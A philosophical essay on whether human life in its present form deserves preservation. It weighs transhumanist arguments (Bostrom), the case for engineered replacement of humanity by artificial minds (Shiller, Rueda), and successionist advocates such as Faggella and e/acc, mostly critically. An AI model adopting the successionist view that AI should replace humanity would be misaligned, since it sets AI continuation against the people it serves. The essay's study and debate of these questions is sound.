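# Preserving the Human Condition as a Moral Commitment

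## What a commitment to the human condition claims

The moral commitment to preserving the human condition is the view that human life in roughly its present form deserves to continue, even if something better could replace it. People who hold this view need not think the present form is ideal, and may want fewer diseases, longer lives and fairer institutions. But they resist the idea that humans should be replaced, or change until little of their present life is left, whenever the result would be better on balance.

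Two groups reject the view most directly. Transhumanists hold that people should be free, or encouraged, to use technology to become posthuman, with capacities far beyond the present human range. Successionists hold that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity. Bioconservatives, by contrast, oppose technologies that would radically alter human capacities.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers largely neglected the ethics of human extinction until recently, and that those who now write about it disagree on what "humanity" is. Much of the disagreement over preserving humanity starts with this question of definition, before any question of value arises.

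### Five things one might preserve

The most obvious thing to preserve is the species, *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns observes that humanity, in the everyday sense, ends when the last member of the species dies. She then describes three cases in which the species survives but most people would still feel that its survival had lost its point. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, so nobody makes music or does science. In the third, everyone leads a wretched life under a totalitarian world government. These cases show that the survival of the species is not enough, but not that it is dispensable, which is a further and much more contested claim.

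The virus leaves the species in place but destroys the traits that human beings typically share, such as reason and complex language. These traits are usually called "human nature," whatever their explanation, though philosophers dispute whether human nature exists.

The human condition consists of the circumstances in which human beings live. The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave the best-known modern account of it in *The Human Condition* (1958), which matches three activities to the conditions they depend on. Labour is the unending task of keeping the body alive, and its condition is life itself. Work produces durable things, and its condition is "worldliness", meaning that humans live among made objects intended to outlast them. Action is what people do directly with one another, above all in politics, and its condition is plurality, the fact that many people share the earth and no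 two are the same. Action would be pointless if people were all identical and equally predictable. Birth and death underlie all three activities. Arendt emphasises birth, or "natality", because every newcomer can begin something that nobody foresaw.

Arendt insists that the human condition is not human nature. She imagines people emigrating to another planet, where they would live under conditions largely of their own making. Labour, work and action as we know them would no longer make sense, but the emigrants would still be human. So the human condition, or most of it, could end while human beings lived on. Arendt also doubts that humans could ever define their own nature, and compares the attempt to "jumping over our own shadows".

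Arendt says that whatever people make immediately becomes part of the condition they live under, so humans have been altering that condition for as long as they have made things. This makes it hard to preserve the condition whole, and its defenders have to say which circumstances matter. Arendt lists life itself, natality and mortality, worldliness, plurality, and the earth. Defenders tend to mean birth, embodiment, dependence on others, vulnerability, ageing and death. The lists overlap, but the second leaves out the earth, so people could move to Mars without losing anything the defenders list.

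Arendt is at best a partial ally of preservation. Her prologue opens with the satellite launched in 1957, which was greeted with relief as a first step out of humanity's imprisonment on earth. She suspects the same wish to escape behind attempts to create life in a test tube and to extend the lifespan far past a hundred years, and she calls it a "rebellion against human existence as it has been given". Her tone is not admiring, but she does not argue there that the rebellion is wrong. She says that whether to go through with it is a political question, which neither scientists nor professional politicians should decide for everyone else.

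A fourth candidate is the existence of persons, meaning beings with capacities such as self-consciousness and autonomy, whether or not they are human. Finneron-Burns considers uploads, which are human minds moved from brains to computers with their memories, values and consciousness intact. If uploads go on making discoveries and enjoying their lives, persons will exist long after human bodies no longer do.

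Finally, there is the lineage and culture that began with humans, which ties each generation to earlier ones through descent, teaching and memory. Johann Frick, in a case Finneron-Burns reports, imagines human generations that follow one another without knowing that any earlier generation existed, so each starts from scratch. The species and its traits survive, and there are still plenty of persons, but Frick thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) describes a contrasting case in which no human organisms remain, but there are billions of emulated minds derived from scans of humans in the distant past, with a psychology and virtual bodies much like ours. In this case, the lineage in some sense survives without the species.

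### Three ways of losing them

Humanity could die out and leave nobody behind, or it could be replaced, dying out while other beings live on in its place. It could also be transformed, if existing people and their descendants changed step by step until they were no longer human in the present sense. Transformation need not involve anyone's early death.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who works on the ethics of extinction, has names for these possibilities, but the names change between writings, so plain descriptions are safer. Torres's article in Salon (2023) uses "terminal extinction" for the permanent disappearance of the species and "final extinction" for the same event with no successors. In the Daily Nous discussion *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, "terminal" already implies no successors, and "phyletic extinction" refers to *Homo sapiens* becoming a new posthuman species.

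Replacement and transformation can be hard to tell apart. Uploading transforms the woman who enters the scanner if she wakes up inside the machine, but if the mind that wakes is only a copy, she has died and been replaced. Which of these happens depends on what it takes for a person to survive, and people who agree about everything else may disagree about that.

Philosophers disagree about what would make human extinction bad. Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes *Going Extinct*, the process, from *Being Extinct*, the state that follows, as one might distinguish dying from being dead. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as the process is bad, because of the suffering and the lives cut short. If everyone freely chose to have no children and the species faded away, nothing bad would necessarily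 have happened. Torres holds a qualified version of this view. On further-loss views, the state adds losses of its own. Derek Parfit thought the difference between 99% of humanity dying and everyone dying was far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying. Henry Sidgwick saw no obvious wrong in one person's celibacy but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them reject using force to bring it about.

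Anyone who objects even to a painless and voluntary end of humanity needs a further-loss view, and an unusual one. The most familiar further loss is the loss of future lives. Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population. But enough flourishing successors could make up for that loss, so someone who sees no other loss in extinction has no objection to replacement and might welcome it. Torres remarks that some further-loss theories become pro-extinctionist when "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*. The commitment to the human condition must therefore rest on something that other beings could not supply, however well they lived.

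### Narrow and broad senses of "humanity"

In the narrow sense, "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*; in the broad sense, it also includes successors. Nick Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres points out that if a superintelligent machine killed everyone on Earth, humanity would have survived on Bostrom's definition, because the machine would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. Humanity would also have survived on Greaves and MacAskill's definition if the machine counted as a descendant and had the required moral status. In either case, all three writers could call the deaths of billions of people a horror, but by their definitions it would not be human extinction.

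Two people can agree that "humanity should survive" and want opposite things, because "humanity" can mean the human species or any worthy descendants. Someone who means the species would see a world of happy machines as a complete failure, while someone who means worthy descendants might spend his working life trying to build them.

Choosing the correct definition of humanity will not end the dispute. Finneron-Burns proposes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity ends in the virus case, in the wretched world, and if uploads take over, even if they can do everything that humans can. She defends the definition partly on the ground that it fits what many people value. Mogensen says explicitly that whom we should count as human depends on why we wanted humanity to survive. Someone who wants to conserve an existing thing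 of value will look for similarity in body and mind to people now alive. Someone who wants good values to govern the future can accept very alien descendants, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". If Mogensen is right, and it is hard to see how he could be badly wrong, each side's definition already contains its answer to the dispute.

### Four strengths of the commitment

People also talk past each other about how much the commitment claims. To call it "legitimate" may be to say any of the following:

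1. The attachment is not a mistake.
2. Those who have it may act on it.
3. Everyone has a pro tanto reason to honour it, that is, a reason with real weight that other reasons can outweigh.
4. A community may enforce it on those who reject it.

A more ordinary attachment shows how different these are. A woman's first language has a few thousand speakers left. Her children would have more books and better jobs if the family switched to a larger language, but she wants them to keep the small one. Few would call her confused, and most would say she may speak it at home, even if doing so somewhat limits her children's prospects. It is less clear whether a stranger on another continent has any reason to care about the language. Whether a state may compel reluctant families to school their children in it is a different sort of question, because it also depends on liberty and authority, not just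 the worth of the language.

An argument for one claim on the list seldom supports the next. Finneron-Burns, drawing on Bernard Williams, suggests that although it makes no difference to the cosmos whether humans or machines do science and make art, it may matter *to us* that humans do. If it does, that helps to show that the attachment is no mistake, and perhaps that people may act on it, but it does not yet give a reason to someone who doesn't share the attachment. Critics, too, can mistake an objection to one claim for an objection to all four. A proof that banning human enhancement would be unjust refutes only the claim about enforcement.

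An outcome can also be bad even if bringing it about is not wrong. On T. M. Scanlon's contractualist theory, roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Torres cites Finneron-Burns's conclusion that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it did no involuntary harm to the interests of present people, so the extinction would not be wrong. Someone could accept this and still think the end of the human condition would be a very great loss.

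### Three futures

Three imagined futures make the disagreement precise. In *Continue*, humans go on much as they are, and the total value of the future is 100. In *Transform*, people choose to change themselves until they no longer have the present human limits, and the total is 150. In *Replace*, humans die out painlessly and by consent, conscious artificial successors live on, and the total is also 150.

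The numbers are stipulated; nobody has measured such totals or knows how to. The numbers represent impersonal value, which counts the same no matter who has it or who is judging. They are not evidence that posthuman or artificial lives would be better than human ones.

| | Continue | Transform | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| *Homo sapiens* | survives | probably becomes something else | dies out |
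| Typical human traits | survive | change greatly | survive only where successors share them |
| Human condition | survives | largely gone | gone |
| Persons | yes | yes | yes, if the successors are self-conscious and autonomous |
| Lineage and culture | continue | continue | continue only if successors take them up |

Because *Replace* is consensual and painless, an equivalence theorist would have no objection to it, so whatever still seems wrong with it must lie in the state of affairs afterwards. Because the totals are equal, people's responses to the cases help show what they are attached to. Someone who would accept *Transform* but not *Replace* probably cares about the human lineage, or about the people now alive and their fate. Someone who also rejects *Transform* cares about the human condition itself, or about the traits that go with it.

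A defender of *Continue* can reject the numbers, arguing that much of what makes a life good depends on human limits, so a world without those limits could never reach 150. Or she can accept the numbers but deny that the larger total determines which option to choose. Accepting them is bolder, because she then concedes everything her opponents say about how much value is at stake.

*Continue* is a future for everybody, including people who would gladly have taken the change. Calling the choice of *Continue* reasonable might mean only that the chooser has made no mistake, and someone who chooses on other people's behalf needs a stronger claim than that.

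## The case for going beyond humanity

People can choose *Transform* or *Replace* over *Continue* without disliking human beings. The best advocates of these options value what nearly everyone values, such as health, understanding, love and music, and want lives to contain more of it than human lives can. They start from the premise that how well lives go for those who live them is what matters. Being human then matters only as a means, through the ways a human body and lifespan help or hinder someone in living well.

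The premise leaves open whose lives should go well. Someone who wants a better life for herself and the people she knows has reason to choose *Transform*, since she must survive the change to enjoy that life. If she only wants the world to contain better lives, whoever lives them, *Replace* will suit her just as well.

### Becoming posthuman

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that most people could have good reason to want to become posthuman. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity that greatly exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. He considers three such capacities: healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive; cognition, which includes the appreciation of music and humour as well as memory and reasoning; and emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond appropriately to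 events and other people. A woman still fully healthy and active at 170 would be posthuman on this definition even if nothing else about her had changed, and she might well still belong to *Homo sapiens*.

Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that some way of becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive, though not necessarily the same way for each. He does not claim that every posthuman life would be good, and he sets aside the feasibility, cost, risks and social effects of becoming posthuman. So even if he is right, it does not follow that anyone should attempt it.

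Bostrom bases his case for a longer healthspan on what people already want. In one survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But when they were later asked whether reaching 100 would be worth having to watch their diet, exercise, and avoid smoking, alcohol and stress, 64% said yes. Bostrom suspects that people give more revealing answers when a question sounds like a real choice, though the second question may also have led respondents to picture a healthier old age. He finds better evidence among people who are already old. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. If most people want to go on living at every age humans have reached so far, it would be odd if a longer healthy life stopped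 being worthwhile just past the current maximum.

Bostrom argues similarly about cognition. Musically gifted people tend to work harder at music than people without an ear for it, which suggests that extra ability is still rewarding at the top of the human range. It would be a strange coincidence if more ability stopped being rewarding exactly where that range ends. This evidence is thin, and Bostrom himself calls it anecdotal. He also admits in a note that gifted people may have become gifted because they already cared more about music. The case is even harder to make for emotion, because nobody can say what a new emotion would be like. But children cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love, and Bostrom thinks we may be just as unable to see the value of emotions we have never felt.

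Bostrom also argues more generally that posthuman capacities would allow far more ways of living than human capacities do, so it would be surprising if the human ones included all the best. He imagines a tribe living in a deep, narrow valley. A sage tells them that plains, forests and a sea lie beyond the ridge, and they could reasonably suppose that something valuable is out there. They could just as reasonably suppose that something out there might kill them, but this is no objection to a claim about *some* posthuman lives. The analogy makes that claim plausible, but it doesn't show how likely we are to reach a good posthuman life instead of a bad one.

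A life can be good without being good for a given person to acquire. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man, whom Bostrom calls Joe Bloggs. But turning Bloggs into Haydn would wipe out Bloggs's memories, goals and personality, so Bloggs would not be there to enjoy it. Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman could avoid this, and he lists the conditions under which a person would most clearly survive the change:

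- it adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones;
- it happens gradually;
- she freely and competently chooses each step;
- she can still exercise her old capacities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires;
- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change makes sense within the story of her life.

Bostrom answers doubts about whether a person would survive becoming posthuman by comparing the change to growing up. If we use a generous standard of identity, on which a baby survives becoming an adult, then an adult could also survive becoming posthuman, at least if the change is no more profound. On a stricter standard neither survives, yet nobody thinks it a misfortune to grow up. This is a good argument against treating every break in identity as a disaster, but an adult, unlike a baby, has a marriage, friends or projects to lose. Bostrom accepts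 that becoming posthuman could be bad for Mr Bloggs if Mrs Bloggs badly wanted him to stay human and he would never go against her central wishes. He adds in a note that a man's own firm and considered desire to stay human could have the same effect. He treats Mr Bloggs as a special case, though people deeply committed to a human life among other humans may not be that rare.

Others object that what is good for a creature depends on what kind of creature it is. A clover would not benefit from becoming a rhododendron, and perhaps a human would not benefit from becoming a posthuman. Bostrom answers that plants have interests only in a figurative sense, whereas people care about things, possibly including things outside their present way of life. Humans have reason to sleep, for example, but that is not a reason to refuse to become someone who never needs sleep.

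Bostrom's conclusion is about individuals, and it is much weaker than the claim that the whole species should change. If he is right, someone who wants to become posthuman is not confused about what is good for her, and she may want the change for the same reasons people see a doctor or go to university.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes much further. He argues that we should engineer our own extinction, so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. His argument has five premises:

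1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love.
2. We will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy, so that the creatures' lives are significantly better than ours.
3. Where we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are.
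4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that now support human lives would do more good if they supported artificial ones.
5. Humanity can come to an end at comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.

In Shiller's proposal, people might have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each human generation might be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He does not call for force or suicide. He thinks replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do as a species, but does not insist that we have an obligation to. It may not be wrong to refuse, and people may have a right to natural children if they want them.

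Shiller calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle, and defends it with a principle few people reject, that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Suppose we adopt a policy of burning fuel that warms the climate for centuries. The policy affects who meets whom and when they conceive, so the people who later suffer from the warming would not have existed without the policy. If their lives are still worth living, it has not made them worse off. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Most people think the policy is wrong anyway. Shiller infers that a duty not to lower future well-being must be a duty not to choose a worse-off population over a better-off one, rather than a duty to particular future people. We should then have the same sort of reason to choose a better-off population over the one we would otherwise get,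 which is the third premise. He adds that if harms to the future counted and benefits did not, we could hardly adopt any long-range policy, because nearly all of them do some harm as well as good.

One could reply that changing the future's present course for the worse is worse than failing to change it for the better. Shiller answers that there is no present course when the future depends so heavily on our choices. That answer is less convincing here than it might be elsewhere, because human beings having human children is about as clear a default as one could find. But a default is only what will happen if nobody intervenes, and someone who appeals to it still has to explain why it deserves any protection.

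Premises 1, 2 and 5 are true by stipulation in the imagined future *Replace*. Premise 4 effectively holds too, because the choice rules out having both populations in full. That leaves only premise 3, so anyone who accepts the numbers and still prefers *Continue* has to reject or limit it.

She may not have to reject much of it. In the climate case, one group of humans would exist in place of another. Shiller extends the principle to artificial beings existing in place of humans, on the grounds that what a creature is made of makes no moral difference. One could agree that we should prefer better-off human generations to worse-off ones but deny that we should prefer better-off machines to humans. She still needs to explain, though, what is lost if humans no longer exist.

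Shiller considers a few suggestions and thinks they all fail. If imperfection makes lives better, we could give the artificial creatures just the right amount of it, and it would be remarkable luck if humans already had that amount. If diversity is good, artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do. A designed creature could not, by definition, be natural, but he thinks it ad hoc to make naturalness a chief virtue. He attributes the remaining reluctance to an attachment to ourselves, of the kind that also leads people to favour their own sex or race. He admits that sceptics may read the argument as a *reductio*, a reason to give up one of its assumptions rather than accept its conclusion.

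Shiller weakens his own thesis when he replies that, if the survival of the species has some value, we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. Humanity would then not be extinct. Most of the resources would already have gone to the artificial creatures, so removing the last few communities would gain almost nothing. His premises therefore support a world with very few humans much better than a world with none.

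Transhumanists can also reply to Shiller that we could improve human beings instead. He answers that building good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that evolution did not make easy to repair, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. These are guesses about engineering. If they are wrong and *Transform* would yield as much as *Replace*, as in the futures imagined here, premise 3 gives no reason to choose *Replace*.

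### Whether we would owe it to posthumans to disappear

In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, the philosopher Jon Rueda (2022) takes up an idea of Julian Savulescu's that Shiller also uses. Savulescu holds that if people are going to have a child, they should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best prospects of a good life. Rueda applies this to the species. Humanity evidently intends to have descendants, so perhaps it should have the best descendants it can. He formulates this as a duty to direct human enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than what came before it. He has in mind heritable genetic changes, which might accumulate until the altered population could no longer have children with everyone else and so became a new species by the usual biological test.

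Rueda thinks that, on a strictly impartial view, this duty would push us towards extinction. If well-being matters equally whoever has it, we should produce as much of it as we can, even if another species enjoys it. In his example, a posthuman life contains twice the welfare of a human one, so a posthuman population just over half the size of the human one would contain more welfare in total. Human extinction would then be a duty rather than an act of heroic generosity. Rueda notes the oddity that humanity as a whole would bear this duty and would cease to exist by fulfilling it.

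He does not accept the duty, partly because we cannot know what posthumans would value. This objection is awkward for transhumanists because Bostrom holds that posthumans could have experiences we can imagine no better than children can imagine romantic love. If so, we are also poorly placed to design their lives. Bostrom can answer that we already value intelligence, health and long life, and have reason to want more of these whatever else posthumans come to care about. This seems right for someone choosing her own next step, who can stop if she dislikes it, but it is much less reassuring when the plan is to design a whole species and then let it replace us.

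Rueda also points out that posthumans might grow dissatisfied and seek their own extinction to make way for something better still. On the impartial view, they should, if they could do it easily enough. No population would be entitled to continue existing merely because it was already living well. Some people will take this as a refutation of the view, but a consistent successionist will say that this is what caring about the future involves.

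### Who holds successionist views now

Outside philosophy journals, the most active advocate is Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher. In *Joscha Bach*, his notes to an interview with the cognitive scientist of that name, he describes his "Worthy Successor" series as an exploration of the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium for people interested in the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel heard him speak there and describes the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

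Faggella told the audience that the flame of consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity, the torch that now carries it, may not be the best one. If AI could carry the flame much further, with kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine, he thinks we should perhaps let it. He calls it silly to tie all our moral hopes to "23 chromosomes". His outlook is the same as Shiller's, but he uses more colourful language and leaves out Shiller's careful limits on force and sacrifice.

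Some others at the symposium were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI, and expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it was fine if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AI systems that had learned from human text. His argument appealed to a very thin form of continuity of lineage and culture. Someone who cares about that continuity would want to know whether these successors would treat the human inheritance as their own or merely have been shaped by it, as we were shaped by our fish and shrew ancestors.

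Samuel also discusses effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" built on faith in the universe's drive towards increasingly intelligent systems, and says that it has no particular allegiance to biology. This starting point differs from Shiller's. Someone who cares about good lives has no reason to welcome intelligence for its own sake, because a highly intelligent system might live badly or have no experience at all.

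The public has only second-hand accounts of the best-known exchange on this subject, between Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page. Musk, the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, testified that he once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said that Page thought this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it an "oft-told story", and Musk told it in support of his own case. The physicist Max Tegmark remembers Page making a milder claim. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Tegmark writes that Page argued at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next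 step in cosmic evolution, a view one can hold without being content for everyone to die.

It is hard to say how many people hold such views. Samuel considers them highly influential, and reports that the symposium drew staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as from think tanks that shape American AI policy. But not everyone who attended shares these views. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to say that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks the believers are few but hold positions of great influence, which is consistent with both Samuel's account and Faggella's remark.

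Critics have also tried to explain why the view spreads. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* traces the view's appeal to the pain of thinking about AI risk, which is easier to bear if people see humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable. That may well be true of some people, but it has no bearing on whether Shiller's premises are correct, just as the comfort of believing that humans are special doesn't show that the belief is false.

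### Successors without consciousness

Shiller's argument depends on there being somebody to enjoy the better lives. A more cautious proposal, which treats artificial successors as insurance against human extinction, faces the same doubt. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, regard human extinction as a grave loss. If sentient life exists only on Earth, its end might be the end of value in the universe. So if climate change or an incurable virus were slowly and unstoppably killing everyone, they think we should try to leave artificial successors to preserve some of what would otherwise be lost.

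Lavazza and Vilaça imagine humanoid robots that learn to replicate particular people by observing them. They take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother fears that her sick daughter will die and wants a robot to learn to take the girl's place. They concede that such robots would probably not be conscious in the way humans are, but think the robots would still have some value because they might act in ways we would call moral and make sacrifices for one another. The robots might also try to restart life from its chemical components, or speed up its evolution, until conscious beings existed again.

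Alexandre Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that a world of unconscious successors would be worth much. He thinks few of us would accept extra years of life as sleepwalkers, unaware of anything we did, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He sees little more value in a planet of machines that advance science and the arts with no conscious observer. The example is persuasive against the claim that the machines' own activities would preserve much value. It does not address the hope that they might restart conscious life, since the value would then lie in the lives that came later. Erler suggests arguing instead for developing conscious successors, which would be a stronger case.

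But it might be very hard to tell whether anyone had succeeded. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss a test that looks for signs of consciousness in how a machine handles ideas such as reincarnation and out-of-body experience. They note that advanced language models could easily pass it unless their training prevented them, and that a machine with no inner life might also pass. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* adds that, besides being conscious, successors would be easier to accept if they were clearly many distinct individuals and had art, philosophy and curiosity, which a machine might never develop if it had no use for them.

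Shiller can set aside the doubt about whether machines could be conscious, because he assumes they could and asks what we should do then. He also says that relying only on this doubt is precarious, since better science might remove it. *Replace* stipulates that the successors are conscious, but anyone who wanted to bring it about could not take that for granted. Suppose that conscious successors would be worth 150, unconscious ones would be worth nothing, and *Continue* is worth a certain 100. An impartial chooser who goes by expected value should then replace humanity only if she is more than two-thirds confident that the successors would be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça need much less confidence, because they would turn to successors only when humanity was already dying, and even a slim chance of preserving something is better than none.

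### The costs to people now alive

Shiller's principle applies only if the burden of replacement is comparatively low, so he can say that it does not apply if replacement would be miserable for those who live through it. But the burden need only be *comparatively* low, and he also says that the reasons for replacement grow stronger with every later generation that benefits. If the successors' civilisation might last a million years, almost any burden on a few generations of humans will look low by comparison. Shiller does rule out force, but he needs a further principle to do so, because the promise of a large enough benefit would otherwise seem to permit it.

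Rueda thinks the burdens would be considerable even without force. Unequal access to enhancement could create new hierarchies, and human and posthuman populations might have to live side by side for a long time without any guarantee of peace. Money spent on enhancing the species would not go to reducing poverty or slowing climate change. The generations who bore these burdens could not be sure that posthumans would ever exist, since an asteroid or a nuclear war might stop the process partway.

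An advocate can answer that people would gain from enhancement along the way, and that the eventual benefit might be great and lasting enough to justify the burdens. Rueda grants both points but still thinks it unfair, and possibly irrational, to impose heavy and certain burdens for a distant and uncertain benefit. The first point is a fairly strong reply to him when people want the enhancements for themselves, as in Bostrom's argument. It fails for *Replace*, because nobody alive becomes healthier or wiser when an artificial child is made in place of a human one.

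Rueda expects large parts of the population to refuse consent. Shiller would let them have natural children, and humanity will survive as long as enough of them do. Successionists who want to respect that choice can hope for a mixed world, in which most of the good lives are artificial and some are human. This could give them much of what they want, and they would have no reason to consider it second best unless the human minority used up much of what the others needed.

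### People as containers

If only well-being matters, and not who has it, then people seem to matter only as containers for it. Faggella's torch is an example, since nobody minds which torch carries the flame. Most of us do not think of people this way. Parents whose daughter dies wanted her in particular to be happy, so having a happier son later does not make up for her death, even if the family now contains more happiness than it would have with her.

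The objection is very strong against killing some people to make room for others, but Shiller proposes no such thing. In *Replace*, everyone now alive lives out a full life, and the humans who are never born cannot be treated as containers because they never exist. He can add that people who choose, before conception, to have a happier child rather than a less happy one are not usually accused of failing to love anybody. He and Rueda do need to explain whom we would benefit by creating the successors. Rueda borrows an answer from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that possible people who would have happy lives have an interest in existing. Many philosophers find such interests mysterious. Shiller avoids relying on them by leaving open why we have duties to the future and insisting only that almost everyone thinks we have some.

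Samuel objects that successionists call AI more valuable without saying to whom. Value, she says, is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". But successors who could enjoy their lives would also be valuable to themselves. If value is always relative to a valuer, no neutral ranking puts either them or us above the other. That would undermine the claim that we ought to make way for them, which relies on such a ranking, but it wouldn't give anyone outside humanity a reason to want us to stay.

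The container objection therefore protects persons of any kind from being sacrificed for a larger total. It would protect conscious machines, once they existed, as firmly as it protects us. But it gives no reason for there to be humans in the future if there could instead be others who were just as much persons and lived better.

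## Human dignity and human nature

If conscious successors would be persons just as much as we are, a defender of *Continue* needs a reason other than personhood to want humans in the future. One traditional answer is that all human beings have a worth, usually called "human dignity", because they share a human nature. On this view, anyone who alters that nature puts the worth at risk.

In the Aristotelian tradition, a creature's nature sets the ends it must reach to flourish. A human being lives well by fulfilling human nature, and changing that nature cannot help her do so. *Human Nature and the Transhuman* (2026) points out that anyone who rejects natural purposes must find the good either in consequences, as utilitarians do, or in autonomy, as Kantians do. Transhumanists typically defend their proposals in one of these two ways. So an Aristotelian and a transhumanist may disagree about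 whether posthumans could live well even before considering any particular posthuman life. Several recent defenders of human dignity hope to persuade people who do not believe in natural purposes, so they need other arguments.

### Equal standing and excellence

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) distinguishes two senses of "dignity". The first is a moral status, an inalienable right to a basic level of respect. The second is excellence, the quality of being noble or worthy. In *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, Clarke and Savulescu (2021) define a being as having moral status when its interests matter morally for its own sake. Most people suppose that all ordinary adults have "full" and equal moral status, so a fraudster has the same status as a saint, even though he has much less dignity in the second sense.

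Arguments about enhancement often conflate the two senses of dignity. Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist whom Bostrom quotes, writes that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be too. He also predicts that people who gained technical mastery over their own nature would resemble the inhabitants of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, contented as cows, with debased tastes, drugged happiness and no deep longings. These people would have lost excellence, but not necessarily their rights. If they had lost their rights, Huxley's controllers would not be wronging them by keeping them stupid and docile, and Kass surely thinks the controllers are wronging them.

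Bostrom replies that Huxley's characters are not posthuman. Most of them have engineered mental disabilities, and their rulers discourage nearly everyone from thinking independently, so the novel is about a state that uses technology to cripple people. He is right about the novel. Kass could say that people might choose shallow contentment without being forced to, but that is a reason to avoid particular changes, whereas Kass claims that the result is inevitable. Bostrom accepts that some changes to human nature would be debasing. He denies only that we should treat what is natural as a guide to what is good, since cancer, dementia and a readiness to torture one another are also natural.

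Elsewhere Bostrom draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity as a quality. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* criticizes him for passing over Kolnai's warnings against the kind of posthuman world he goes on to imagine. If the criticism is fair, that world would be less dignified than Bostrom thinks, though posthumans might still live in some better way. Dignity in this sense varies so much from one life to another that it is a poor basis for objecting to posthuman lives in general.

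### Factor X and equal rights

Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, recounts that the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight intellectuals which idea, if people embraced it, would most threaten the welfare of humanity. The political economist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. Fukuyama, in *Transhumanism*, warned that equality might be its first victim. When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, women and black people did not count. Only slowly and painfully did advanced societies accept that simply being human entitles a person to political and legal equality. Fukuyama thinks this equality rests on the belief that we all share a human essence, which matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. In his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he calls it "Factor X". His argument runs roughly as follows:

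1. Human beings differ greatly in their abilities but have equal rights.
2. They have equal rights because they share an essence that these differences do not affect.
3. Biotechnology could change that essence in some people and not in others.
4. Biotechnology could therefore destroy the basis of equal rights.

The second premise is hard to assess without knowing what Factor X is. Fukuyama concedes that there is "no simple answer" to this question (quoted in Roache and Savulescu 2016, *Enhancing Conservatism*). He suggests that Factor X is reason, language, moral choice and emotion coming together in a human whole, rather than any one of them alone.

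The philosopher Richard Arneson (1999) discusses a simple argument by Peter Singer that challenges any such proposal. If the trait that gives humans equal worth is a demanding one, such as rationality, some humans lack it, including infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. If it is undemanding enough for every human to have it, such as the ability to feel pain, many animals have it too. Most of the likely traits also come in degrees, so it is unclear why they should make anyone equal. Requiring a combination of traits would exclude even more humans.

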